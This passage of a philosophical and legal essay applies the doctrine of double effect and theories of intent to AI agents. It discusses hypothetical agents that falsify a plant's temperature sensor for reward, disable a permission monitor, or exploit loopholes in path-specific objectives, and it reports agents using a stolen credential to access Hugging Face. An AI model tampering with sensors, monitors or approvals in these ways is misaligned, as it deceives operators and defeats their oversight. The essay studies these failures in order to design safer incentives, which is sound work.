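Quinn's critics say he puts some cases in the wrong category. When Jack invented a story to get Sam out of the library, he didn't foresee the crash that killed Sam. Fischer and colleagues therefore add a version in which Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and expects one to hit Sam. Jack's agency is now direct, because he deliberately sends Sam away for his own purpose and Sam dies as a result. But Jack gains nothing from Sam's death, so he seems more like the strategic bomber.

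A second man, Bill, needs Sam dead. He also expects the drunk drivers to kill Sam, but goes to the car park to run him over in case they miss. Bill's flashy car distracts Sam, who swerves onto a railway line, where a train hits him. What Bill planned for Sam never happened, so it didn't contribute to the death. Quinn's rule therefore classifies Bill's agency as indirect, which is more lenient than its classification of the first man, even though Bill is the one who set out to kill.

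A defender of Quinn could accept the verdict on Jack. Jack moved Sam out of his way like a piece of furniture, knowing that the move would kill him, and that seems to be the attitude Quinn objected to. The verdict on Bill is much harder to accept.

Fischer and colleagues use three cases to raise a further problem. In each, a bomb in a library threatens some valuable books. In the first, we ask Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to carry away the box that contains it. In the second, we ask her to put the books in a steel case, but she forgets and carries off the bomb instead. In the third, we carry the bomb to the far side of the library ourselves and leave it on the table where she is working. In all three cases we expect Mary to die, and she does, but the books survive. Under Quinn's rule, only the first case is direct agency, which implies that our conduct is harder to justify there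 than in the other two. Fischer and colleagues think all three are equally hard to justify. Mary's mistake in the second case surely doesn't improve our conduct, and our conduct in the third is so objectionable partly because her death serves no purpose.

The second case counts strongly against Quinn's wording. The third is less decisive, because killing someone to save books is so plainly wrong that we would struggle to notice a modest difference between two ways of doing it. If the bomb threatened five people instead of some books, more of us might see a difference between moving it to Mary's table and tricking her into carrying it. The choice would then resemble the one between diverting a trolley towards a person and pushing a person in front of it.

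Quinn could try to exclude Jack by requiring the harm to come from precisely the aspect of the involvement that helped the agent. Sam's absence from the library helped Jack, but the drive to the coffeehouse killed Sam, so Jack's agency is indirect on this reading. But the terror bomber's agency would then be indirect too, because he benefits from the civilians seeming dead and harms them by killing them to produce that appearance. The rule would therefore fail in the case that prompted it. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn needs to specify how tightly the involvement and the harm must fit together. The first reading makes the required connection too loose and the second makes it too tight, so the closeness problem recurs in Quinn's rule.

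The same problem arises over what counts as involving someone. In a case that Quinn credits to David Lewis, enemy leaders watching from a distance will believe that a city is destroyed as soon as they see bombs explode over it. The bombs explode an instant before they kill anyone, so the bomber's plan doesn't require any physical effect on the people below. Quinn answers that the bomber still intends to involve them in something, because he intends the bombs to explode over them.

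Fischer and colleagues change the case so that an optical illusion convinces the leaders before the bombs fall. The illusion comes from the process that leads to the bombing, and once the plane begins its final approach, nothing can stop the release. The bomber now needs the approach but not the explosions. If an illusion about the civilians counts as involving them, "involve" means very little. If it doesn't, this bomber's agency is indirect, although killing the civilians seems just as bad as in Lewis's case.

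### Later versions of the rule

McMahan calls his proposal a friendly revision of Quinn's. It applies when an agent means to affect a person and the effect it strictly intends meets one of three conditions. The effect may itself be bad for the person. The agent may believe that the effect is bad for the person under another description. Or the agent may believe that, in the circumstances, the effect is enough to cause significant harm or a high probability of it. The cavers meet the third condition, as does the terror bomber, who believes that bombs landing on people are enough to kill them.

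McMahan's rule refers to what the agent plans, not what happens, so it covers Bill and treats the first two library cases alike. It distinguishes between the two people who send their uncle into the storm, since only one intends to expose him to a risk. It doesn't help with the bomb on Mary's table or the illusion, where the plan requires no effect on the victims.

McMahan also drops the requirement that the act would violate a right even without the intention. Instead, he allows other facts to cancel the objection to direct agency, such as the victim's consent or the victim's duty to do what the agent intends. That duty explains why summoning a juror is acceptable.

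Later philosophers disagree about how much of Quinn's idea to keep. Nelkin and Rickless, who think that every attempt to define closeness fails, follow Quinn's distinction in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) and give it a new rationale. Victor Tadros defends a narrower rule in *The Ends of Harm*. According to Walen's *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, this rule forbids using another person as a means, with limited exceptions, and one uses a person by forming a plan in which that person serves as a tool. Anton Markoc, in a thesis that compares these proposals, points out that a rule against using people doesn't cover the cavers. The man in the passage is only an obstacle to them. Quinn's rule does cover the cavers, because one can involve a person in a plan by getting rid of that person.

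According to Markoc, Wedgwood's own solution is to ask how a virtuous person would react to news of what the agent strictly intended. This person knows general truths, such as that trolleys usually injure the people they hit, but not the particular facts of the case. "A trolley hit a man" is bad news, so someone who pushes a man into a trolley's path intends something bad even if they don't intend his death. Markoc objects that the reaction depends on how the event is reported. "Someone diverted a trolley" is dull news, while "someone diverted a trolley towards a trapped man" is terrible, and the rule doesn't determine which report to use. The same problem arises when an agent corrupts a sensor, because the result could be reported as "the gauge reads normal", which is good news, or as "the gauge is stuck", which isn't.

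Critics also dispute the reason behind these rules. Fischer and colleagues argue that if harming people without their consent is wrong, it is equally wrong whether or not they are useful, and the strategic bomber doesn't ask for consent either. Tadros holds that nobody has a duty to serve another person's ends against their will. Markoc replies, similarly, that if people are entitled to refuse that service, they are equally entitled to refuse to die as a side effect. Reibetanz (1998) adds that people can do seemingly permissible things for the very reasons Quinn finds objectionable, so Quinn's justification would condemn acts that the doctrine should allow.

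These criticisms challenge the claim that direct agency is morally worse, but they don't show that we can't identify it. Someone designing an AI agent may want to prevent a certain kind of plan for reasons largely unrelated to Kantian ethics.

### Taking the victims out of the model

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) contains a definition that resembles Tadros's rule, written for software that checks whether an action satisfies the doctrine. The software represents the situation and what the agent knows as a set of logical formulas, Γ. To test whether one effect, *f*, is a means to a later effect, *g*, it deletes from Γ every formula that mentions an entity involved in *f*. If *g* follows from the full set but the reduced set implies that *g* doesn't happen, *f* is a means to *g*. If the agent can still achieve *g*, *f* is only a side effect.

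In their example, someone throws a stone at a window. Without the stone, the window wouldn't break, so throwing it counts as a means of breaking the window. The definition doesn't use the agent's reasons, though the software separately checks that the agent doesn't intend any bad effect. That check takes the agent's intentions as given, so it can't settle a dispute about closeness.

If we apply the definition to the bombers ourselves, the terror bomber's harm to the civilians is a means, because the enemy wouldn't surrender if the civilians weren't there. This is true whether he needs them to be dead or only to seem dead, since he can achieve neither in their absence. The strategic bomber's harm to them is a side effect, because he would still destroy the factory if they weren't there.

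If the man weren't in the cave, the passage would be open and the others would walk out. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition therefore classifies his death as a side effect, which is the excuse that Foot found ridiculous. It classifies the child's death in the craniotomy the same way, since the mother would be in no danger if there were no child in the birth canal. As we saw earlier, the cavers would have no reason to light the fuse if the man weren't there. But the definition depends on whether the goal would still come about, and when someone acts to remove an obstacle, the goal would come about if the obstacle weren't there.

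| Version | Terror bomber | Strategic bomber | Cavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn: deliberate involvement | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| McMahan: intended effect believed to be harmful | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Tadros: use as a tool | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord: removal of entities | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The answer about the cavers also depends on wording. We remove only the man if the harmful effect is "the man is dead", but we must also remove the mouth of the cave if the effect is "the man in the mouth of the cave is dead". Nobody can then get out, so the death counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this kind of difficulty with the example of a bat that breaks a window. The window is involved in both effects, so removing everything involved in the first makes the second impossible for an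 uninteresting reason. They call the definition "far from perfect" and offer it as a first attempt that is good enough to simulate the scenarios psychologists have used.

The treatment of obstacles is a serious weakness for AI agents. Suppose a monitoring program interrupts an agent whenever it exceeds its permissions, and the agent disables the monitor so that it can finish its task. If we delete the monitor from the model, the agent still finishes its task, so disabling the monitor counts as a side effect. A rule meant to protect oversight has to cover agents that remove oversight as well as agents that exploit it, so it must be as broad as Quinn's version.

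### Forbidding the route through the sensor

Applied to AI, Quinn's idea becomes a rule against acting on the sensor, the record of the reward or the operators' beliefs to reach a goal. An overseer who used this rule would not have to decide whether the agent in the overheating plant intended the reading to be false, because the agent broke the rule by changing the sensor's state to get a normal reading.

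This goes further than Quinn, who objects to involvement only when it leads to harm. Nye's *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* supports that limit with a variant of the trolley case in which we could anaesthetise a man, push him in front of the trolley and put his body back together before he noticed. Nye thinks we would be required to do it. Designers have reason to forbid sensor corruption even when no harm follows, because people use sensors to find out whether harm is happening. Quinn's own reason doesn't apply to sensors, which can't be wronged, but it does apply to operators when an agent makes them believe something because it needs them to act on that belief.

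We can state the rule exactly with a causal diagram of the plant. Arrows run from the agent's action to the sensor's state and the plant's temperature, from both of these to the reading, and from the reading to the reward. A direct arrow from the action to the reward represents the penalty for acting. Another arrow runs from the temperature to the pump damage, which has no outgoing arrows.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define when an agent has a reason to control some part of such a diagram. Suppose *a* is the agent's best action. We let one variable, *X*, take the value that another action, *b*, would have given it, while everything else responds to *a* as usual. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for some *b*, this changes its expected reward:

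U(*a*, *X* as under *b*) ≠ U(*a*).

If several policies are equally good, the inequality must hold for all of them.

The agent gets 9 for altering the sensor. If the sensor stayed as it would be had the agent done nothing, the same action would get −1, so the agent has an incentive to control the sensor. If the temperature were what it would be after a repair, the stuck sensor would still show a normal reading and the agent would still get 9, so it has no incentive to control the temperature. It has no incentive to control the pumps either, because no path leads from them to the reward.

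The calculation resembles the removal form of the counterfactual test, but it specifies what replaces the effect we take away. The replacement is whatever the other action would have produced, so we don't have to imagine some way for the civilians to survive.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward when users click on them. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. The designers can remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the users' original opinions. The posts may still change users' opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

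Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Designers first mark some parts of the world as delicate, meaning that the agent should not use them as a means to an end. They then train the agent to maximise only the effects on its reward that don't pass through the delicate parts. In the plant, they could mark the sensor's state as delicate and calculate each action's value as if the sensor had not changed.

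| Action | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Repairing the cooling system | 6 | 6 |
| Altering the sensor | 9 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the path-specific objective repairs the plant. This objective resembles Nye's interpretation of double effect, which concerns how an action's harms and benefits are connected rather than what the agent intends. In his reading, benefits to some people count less in an action's favour, or not at all, if they come at the expense of others. Similarly, a path-specific objective gives no weight to reward that comes through the sensor.

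### Maintenance, loopholes and untouched sensors

Honest maintenance also works by changing sensors. Suppose the plant is cool but its sensor has failed and shows a high temperature. Recalibrating the sensor itself reduces the agent's reward by 1, but under the ordinary objective recalibration is worth 9 overall, so the agent does it. Under the path-specific objective, we calculate as if the sensor were still broken, so recalibration is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent therefore leaves the sensor broken, and the operators shut down a healthy plant.

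McMahan's exception for consent suggests a remedy, letting the agent work on a sensor when the operators have approved the work. But an agent that gains from approval has a reason to obtain it by any available route, such as using a stolen credential, as one agent did to request data from Hugging Face. The designers would therefore have to treat the approval as delicate too, along with the information the operators base it on.

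Marking beliefs as delicate creates a harder problem. Suppose the agent gets its reward of 10 only when the operators report that the plant is running normally. If we calculate as if their beliefs never changed, repairing the plant is worth −4, because a repair, like tampering, earns the reward by changing what they believe. The agent then does nothing. To preserve the incentive to make repairs, the designers have to allow the path from the temperature through a working sensor to the operators' beliefs, and block only the path that begins with tampering. The diagram doesn't show which ways of changing people's beliefs are legitimate, so the designers have to decide that themselves.

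The agent may also find a route that the designers left out. If it holds a bag of ice against the sensor, the sensor keeps working and its state doesn't change. Suppose this also lowers the agent's reward by 1. Under a path-specific objective that protects only the sensor's state, the trick would be worth 9. The designers can add a variable for the air around the sensor, but then the agent might warm or cool something else. Like the bomber who needs only an illusion, it can get the same result without involving what the rule protects. This approach avoids the question of whether the false reading was intended, but we still have to decide how much of the world counts as part of the sensor.

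The path-specific objective is also difficult to use in practice. To calculate an action's value as if nobody had touched the sensor, the designers must work out what an untouched sensor would have shown. They need another way of knowing the temperature to do that, and clever tampering may leave them without one. If the sensor sat in a sealed box throughout training, both objectives would give the agent the same rewards, so the path-specific one would make no difference.

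Even a perfect version of the rule would permit many harms. Suppose the agent can cool the plant by releasing scalding water into a river, which reduces its reward by only 2. The plant cools down, the sensor shows the true temperature, and the operators have a true belief about it. Releasing the water scores 8 under both objectives, compared with 6 for a proper repair, so the agent releases it and kills the fish. The fish play no part in its plan, just as the civilians near the factory play no part in the strategic bomber's. The designers could add a penalty for damage to the river, but only if they anticipated that damage.

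## Judging the agent without finding that it intended the harm

The agent that releases scalding water into the river does not act in order to kill the fish, but it knows they will die and goes ahead anyway. The remaining way to deal with the closeness problem is to accept that an agent may not intend the harm it causes, and to condemn its action on other grounds, such as what it knew. Criminal courts have long had to do something similar, because a defendant can usually name a purpose other than the harm.

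### What a jury may find

The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution did not claim that the man wanted to kill or seriously injure his son. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

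The judge should have used a direction from an earlier case, Nedrick. As quoted in vLex's *R v Woollin*, it allows jurors to "infer the necessary intention" only if they are sure of two things: that the defendant's actions were virtually certain to kill or seriously injure someone, unless something unexpected intervened, and that he realised this. The House of Lords kept the direction but changed "infer" to "find".

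This wording sets a minimum for finding intention, but it doesn't say that jurors must find intention whenever the minimum is met. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, seemed to go further when he wrote that under the direction "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But the Court of Appeal held in Matthews and Alleyne (2003) that Woollin had not yet laid down a rule of substantive law. According to the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the court found that the trial judge had gone too far by linking proof of intent directly to the defendants' appreciation that death was virtually certain. The court also said there was "very little to choose" between a rule of evidence and a rule of law. Woollin therefore allows a jury to find intention on the basis of foresight but does not define intention as foresight, so jurors who were sure that a surgeon foresaw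 a death could still decline to find that he intended it.

The Law Commission's draft clause would have made foresight part of the definition of intention. As Ashton quotes it, a person intends a result that is not his purpose if "he knows that it would occur in the ordinary course of events" were he to succeed in causing some other result. The US Model Penal Code, which many states have adopted at least in part, instead puts foresight in a separate category from purpose. A person acts purposely if the result is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. A prosecutor can therefore say that the man who bombed his own aircraft killed the passengers knowingly, without claiming that their deaths were his purpose.

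English murder law also deals with some close harms without relying on foresight. Lord Steyn notes that intending to cause really serious injury is enough for murder when the victim dies. Cavers who say they wanted only to blow a man into small pieces have therefore admitted the mental element of murder. So has a bomber who says he needed his victims' bodies to stop working only until the war ended. Legislators could write other offences the same way, by naming a step the plan plainly requires, such as altering a safety sensor, instead of the harm that follows from it.

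### Ashton's two conditions

Ashton turns oblique intent into a formula. Suppose an agent does *a* in order to bring about a result *G*, and *H* is a side effect. For a threshold *C* between 0 and 1, the agent obliquely intends *H* if either of these is true:

P(*H* given *a*) > *C*

P(*H* given *a* and *G*) > *C*

The first condition is that the harm is likely given the action, and the second is that it is likely given that the action achieves its aim. The probabilities are the agent's own, but neither condition refers to its preferences, so it makes no difference whether the agent regrets the harm.

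Ashton shows why the second condition is needed with the example of an aircraft owner whose bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. If it explodes, everyone on board dies and the insurer pays. The probability of the deaths given the action is 0.015, far below any plausible threshold. But the probability of the payout is also 0.015, and the payout never happens without the deaths, so the probability of the deaths given that the plan succeeds is 0.015 / 0.015 = 1. Without the second condition, the owner could avoid a finding of oblique intent by using an unreliable bomb. The Law Commission's clause includes a similar condition, but the direction in Woollin, read literally, does not.

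The first condition covers harms that come from failure. Suppose an agent's attempt to alter a sensor works 1% of the time, and that it starts a fire half the time when it works and every time when it fails. The probability of a fire is 50% given success but 99.5% given the action, so only the first condition would detect this harm at a threshold of 99%.

We can now apply both conditions to the agent in the overheating plant. Suppose it believes that its attempt to alter the sensor has an 80% chance of working. The attempt is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, which is more than the 6 it gets for a repair. If the attempt fails, the operators see the heat and shut the plant down in time. If it works, the pumps have a 99.5% chance of being ruined. The table uses a threshold of 99% and assumes that the bombers and the surgeon are certain of their predictions, except in the case of the unreliable bomb.

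| Action and side effect | Probability given the action | Probability given success | Obliquely intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting the unreliable bomb: deaths on board | 1.5% | 100% | Yes |
| Altering the sensor: a false reading | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| Altering the sensor: ruined pumps | 79.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Bombing the factory: deaths nearby | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Removing the cancerous womb: death of the foetus | 100% | 100% | Yes |

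The agent obliquely intends the falsity of the reading if the causal model has separate variables for the normal reading and its falsity, and directly intends the false normal reading if the model has a single variable for it. The choice of variables therefore matters less where the law treats the two kinds of intent alike.

It still matters somewhat, because the second condition requires us to say what the agent was aiming at. Suppose the insurer would also pay if the crew found the bomb and scrapped the aircraft, which has a 10% chance. If the owner's aim is the payout, the probability of deaths given success is only 0.015 / 0.115, or about 13%. If his aim includes the explosion, the probability is 100%. Ashton acknowledges that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent can be read either way. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton says a practical advantage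 of oblique intent is that nobody has to identify what the algorithm directly intended, beyond checking that it was something else. This is true only of the first condition.

### The surgeon and the strategic bomber

The last two rows of the table show the main objection to relying on foresight. The strategic bomber and the surgeon who removes the womb both meet Ashton's conditions, although defenders of double effect developed the distinction between intended and foreseen harm partly to excuse people like these two.

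Ashton's semi-formal definition of direct intent goes even further, because an agent can satisfy it without wanting a result, as long as it could have chosen another action that it believed was less likely to cause that result. His example is a man who aims a loaded gun at someone's head and fires. Ashton thinks courts reason this way because they can't observe the man's thoughts. But the strategic bomber could also have stayed at home, so by this definition he directly intends the deaths near the factory. Ashton acknowledges that an agent designed to avoid such results might become uselessly cautious, like an autonomous car that never leaves the garage.

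The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed an exception for a father who throws his child from a burning house. The father knows that the fall will cause serious injury, but the child will otherwise die in the fire. Smith argued that someone whose purpose is to avoid a result does not obliquely intend that result. This exception may cover the father, who is trying to save the child from harm, but not the surgeon or the bomber, because neither is trying to save the person he kills.

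Courts usually answer the objection by asking whether the defendant was justified. In 2000, the English Court of Appeal considered whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins. The operation would kill the weaker twin, but both would die within months without it. Two of the judges held that under Woollin the surgeons would intend her death. The court still allowed the operation, and one of those two judges relied on the defence of necessity. That defence has limits, and an English court refused it in 1884 to shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy for food.

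If the law works this way, a court can clear the surgeon and the strategic bomber at a later stage by weighing the good that each did, the alternatives, and the size of the harm. But some of its rules at that stage refer to purpose again. In the 1957 trial of the doctor John Bodkin Adams, the judge accepted that a doctor does not commit murder by giving drugs solely to relieve pain, even if they shorten the patient's life. The laws of war allow an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm is not excessive, but forbid making civilians the object of attack. Deciding what counts as the object may raise the closeness problem again.

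Justification also distinguishes two of the agent's options in the plant. If the agent repairs the cooling system, knowing that the noise will wake the neighbours, it obliquely intends to wake them, but preventing an overheated plant from ruining its pumps justifies some lost sleep. If it alters the sensor, it obliquely intends to ruin the pumps, and a slightly higher reward doesn't justify that. These judgments depend on comparing the harms and benefits. The agent's reward includes neither the lost sleep nor the damage to the pumps, so the designers would have to supply the comparison.

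### Knowing the facts

Intention is usually about results. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), which advises judges on directing juries, explains that knowledge is usually about circumstances, such as whether an item is prohibited. To be guilty of handling stolen goods, a person must know or believe that the goods are stolen, but need not want them to be.

This suits harms that consist of something the agent wants together with a fact that was already true. The agent in the plant wants the normal reading and only knows about the heat that makes it false. The law of deceit divides lying in the same way. Under the four-part test Ashton reports, the speaker must make a statement of fact, know it is false, and intend the other person to act on it, and that person must be harmed by doing so. The man who sells a car with a cracked engine block can meet every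 part without caring whether the engine is cracked, because he intends the buyer to rely on what he says and knows it is false. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* describes a similar account of deception in ordinary thought, where the speaker intends someone to believe a statement they know is false.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit the same pattern. They wanted access to certain files, and they already lacked permission. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence by using a computer with intent to secure access that he knows is unauthorised. A human who did what the agents did could not escape liability by saying that he wanted the access and did not care whether he had permission.

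This answers the closeness problem better than a general rule about near certainty does, at least for harms of this kind. It doesn't make the surgeon who removes a womb an intentional killer, because the death is a result of what he does, not a circumstance. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to the cavers' case.

Knowledge can be hard to prove too. The guidance for English judges defines knowledge as true belief and says that mere suspicion isn't enough. But if a defendant deliberately avoided finding out, a jury may treat that as evidence of knowledge. An agent that skipped its usual temperature check just before altering the sensor might fit that description. The description would be harder to apply to an agent that had learned by trial and error which actions bring reward, and that represented neither the heat nor the fact that the reading was false. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate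 System 1-Like Intentionality* considers whether the law might treat such agents as unable to act intentionally, by analogy with people acting in a state of automatism.

### Recklessness and the people behind the agent

If the agent in the plant believed that the pumps had a 5% chance of being ruined, it would not meet a 99% threshold under either of Ashton's conditions. It might still be reckless. In England, a person is reckless if he is aware of a risk and takes it when that is unreasonable in the circumstances known to him. The Judiciary of England and Wales gives the example of someone throwing a glass during a disturbance in a pub. If the jury aren't sure that he intended to hit anyone, they then ask whether he realised he might, and whether it was unreasonable to take that risk. The Model Penal Code similarly requires that a person consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable"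 risk, and that doing so depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

These tests don't require anyone to say exactly what the agent was aiming at, but they are difficult to apply because someone has to decide which risks are reasonable. Ashton points out that a 0.5% chance of breaking a window isn't the same as a 0.5% chance of killing someone, so no single probability can serve as the threshold. He thinks it is harder for a programmer to prevent an agent from being reckless than to prevent it from intending harm, because preventing recklessness requires a ranking of possible harms and an outside standard that may change. It is also unclear whether to compare the agent with a reasonable person or with a reasonable algorithm.

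Current law applies these standards to people and companies. An AI agent can't commit a crime. Ashton explains that this may leave a gap in liability even when the agent's owner expected the harm, because someone can be an accessory only if another party commits the offence. He suggests that a clear definition of intent for algorithms would at least make it harder for an owner to claim not to have known what the agent was trying to do.

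Legal writers have suggested several ways to assign liability without finding that the agent itself intended the harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reports Ashton's proposal for using oblique intent to decide whether an AI system's developers are criminally liable. It adds that civil law could use negligence, which requires only that the result was reasonably foreseeable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law can ascribe intentions to AI agents that have none and can judge their actions by objective standards. In both cases, a company could be liable even if nobody could say whether its agent intended a false reading or only a normal one.

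*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using an AI system's goals as a substitute for a guilty mind. A reward function explicitly designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of specific intent to infringe. A broad goal, such as maximising user engagement at all costs, might point to recklessness or negligence when it foreseeably leads to harmful content. By this reasoning, a company that rewarded the agent for a normal sensor reading would not have intended the damage to the pumps, but might have been reckless to leave the agent free to alter the sensor. This is a reasonable judgement about the company but a less reliable one about the agent, since training can produce an agent whose goal differs from the one its designers wrote down.

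*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers. They would be judged on whether their system stops for human confirmation at legally important points, such as a large financial commitment, an irreversible change or a possible harm to outsiders. Agents that run for long periods would also need logs detailed enough to show when they departed from their instructions, because a single permission at the start does little to control what they do weeks later. Courts would not have to judge whether the AI's outputs were reasonable, which would take expertise that most judges and juries lack. If the plant's agent had to request confirmation before touching any sensor, a court could check whether the developers had built in that requirement, and would not need to decide what the agent intended.

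A sensible standard of this kind would cover most of the damage that worries an operator. But it gives no way to compare two agents that caused equal harm, one deliberately and one through indifference. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that it is reasonable to hold manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when they cause it negligently or accidentally. It uses "intention" in a restricted sense, to mean the state of the world an agent plans towards. If that state is described narrowly, the manufacturer of the agent that falsifies a reading escapes the higher standard, so its liability would depend on how the closeness problem is resolved.

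### Unjust without being intended

In a 2001 reply to critics of their theory of action, the Catholic natural law theorists John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle defended a philosophical version of the view that an act can be wrong even if the harm was not intended. They hold that what people intend depends on the plan they adopt, as they themselves understand it. A surgeon who crushes a child's skull to get it through the birth canal therefore need not intend the child's death, even if he is certain of it. Many readers have found that conclusion outrageous, and it would be if it meant that the surgeon had nothing to answer for.

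Finnis, Grisez and Boyle hold that people are responsible for the side effects they accept as well as for what they intend, and that accepting a side effect can be gravely unjust. They ask whether it is fair to impose the harm on the person who suffers it, and appeal to the Golden Rule. The cavers can truthfully say that they only wanted the passage clear. But if rescuers were coming for the man blocking it, the cavers saved themselves in a way that killed him, and they would hardly have thought it fair if he had done the same to them.

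The view has considerable advantages. It doesn't need a criterion of closeness, and it leaves intention as a fact about the agent that redescribing the act can't change. It also seems to handle Foot's two versions of the cave better than a rule about intention does. The cavers' aim is the same whether or not the man will drown with them, but fairness depends on what he stands to lose. Foot thought it reasonable to use the dynamite if he was going to drown anyway.

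The drawback is that an absolute rule no longer forbids close harms. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle hold that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, whereas the fairness of a side effect depends on the circumstances. If the surgeon, the cavers and perhaps the terror bomber kill only as a side effect, someone with enough at stake could argue that what they did was fair. A defender can reply that this argument would nearly always be bad, but an absolute prohibition gives a stronger assurance.

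Fairness is easier to apply to an AI agent's owners than to the agent, because the agent may have nothing to lose in the victim's position. One could ask whether the owners would accept the same treatment from a contractor's agent. A plant operator who wouldn't accept falsified readings from a supplier can't fairly allow an agent to send such readings to a regulator.

### A bad aim and a justified act

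Judith Jarvis Thomson, T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm argue, against the doctrine of double effect, that whether an act is permissible does not generally depend on the agent's intention. If they are right, we can decide whether the terror bomber may drop his bombs without first deciding whether he intends people to die or only to look dead.

*Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) quotes Thomson's argument about a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. Thomson thinks it would be strange to tell him that it depends on what he would be aiming at, because he would then have to find the answer by "looking inward". He needs to know about the facility, the children and the war. McMahan replies that a conscientious pilot usually forms his intention after deciding what is permissible, so nobody is asking him to inspect it. A terror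 bomber who already has a plan may want to know whether it is permissible to act for the reason behind it, and we can tell him it isn't.

Kamm has argued that the victims have no right to have a pilot bomb only for good reasons. If the raid's effects justify it, a bad motive gives them no further ground for complaint. In her 2025 article, Kamm applies this thought to genocide. She imagines soldiers who must set off a bomb to defend their country against unjust attackers. The bomb will also kill civilians who make up a large part of an ethnic group, but the military need justifies that number of deaths. The soldiers are too lazy to defend their country and set off the bomb only because they want to destroy the group. Kamm thinks their intention is wrong and open to criticism, but that the act is permissible and should not be a crime. The facts that justified setting off the bomb, including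 the country's need for it, held whether or not the soldiers cared about them.

To test whether the verdict depends on the soldiers' duty to fight, Kamm considers a bystander who has no duty to stop a street attack because it would be too risky. The bystander steps in only when he sees that the attacker is his enemy and that he can injure the attacker. The injury is still necessary to save the victim, and it seems perverse to say that the bystander should have held back because his motive was bad.

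Kamm also argues that we can often condemn an act without appealing to intention. If an army switches to an equally useful target with more civilians nearby, the switch may be evidence of a genocidal aim, but the laws of war already forbid it because it kills more civilians for no military gain. She allows that a bad intention may make an act worse if the act is wrong on other grounds.

Her cases are persuasive where something other than the intended harm is enough to justify the act. They do less to explain why ordinary terror bombing is wrong, where there may be no military target and the benefit comes from the deaths. A critic of double effect needs another objection to terror bombing, such as one to the way the deaths produce the benefit.

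McMahan presses this difficulty with a case about killing and letting die. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man, and you could save the man only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, which is enough to excuse you from saving him. But you realise that the man's organs could save several other people, and that the enemy might damage the organs. So you shoot the man yourself, breaking your bones. He would have died at the same time anyway, and he seems to have no more to complain about than if you had let the enemy kill him. Yet most people think it would be wrong to shoot him. Kamm can explain this by saying that killing is worse than letting die, but then she accepts that a fact about what the agent does can matter even when it makes the victim no worse off. McMahan asks why a fact about what the agent intends could not matter too.

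This is a good reply to the claim that only effects on victims count, but it doesn't show that intention matters, and it doesn't address Kamm's lazy soldiers case. McMahan, who defends the relevance of intention, thought in 2009 that double effect had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers.

### What the agent will do next

The lazy soldiers case has a parallel at the plant. When the plant is cool but a failed sensor shows a high temperature, the agent recalibrates the sensor only to get a normal reading. The operators need the recalibration and would have approved it, so there is no reason to forbid or undo it. But an agent that recalibrates a broken sensor for this reason would also alter a working one when the plant was hot, so the operators have good reason to take away its access to the sensors.

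To predict what an agent will do, we should look for the effect it strictly intends. If we say only that the agent in the hot plant intends a normal reading, we correctly expect it to alter the sensor when the plant is hot, to leave it alone when the plant is cool, and to choose a repair if repairs become cheap enough. If we say that it intends a false reading, we might wrongly expect it to keep the reading false after the plant cools. Bennett's narrow descriptions seemed absurd as accounts of what a bomber is guilty of, but they are useful here because they leave out whatever the plan doesn't need.

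Some rules still refer to intention because the allowed and forbidden versions of an act look the same. Ashton gives the example of spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone can accept, in order to mislead the market about supply or demand. An honest trader may place an identical order and then change his mind. A trading agent's intent to cancel is largely a matter of what it will do next, so a regulator could test for it by running the agent again in a simulated market. It is harder to test whether the agent also intended to mislead anyone, because it may need other traders to move the price without needing them to be wrong about supply or demand.
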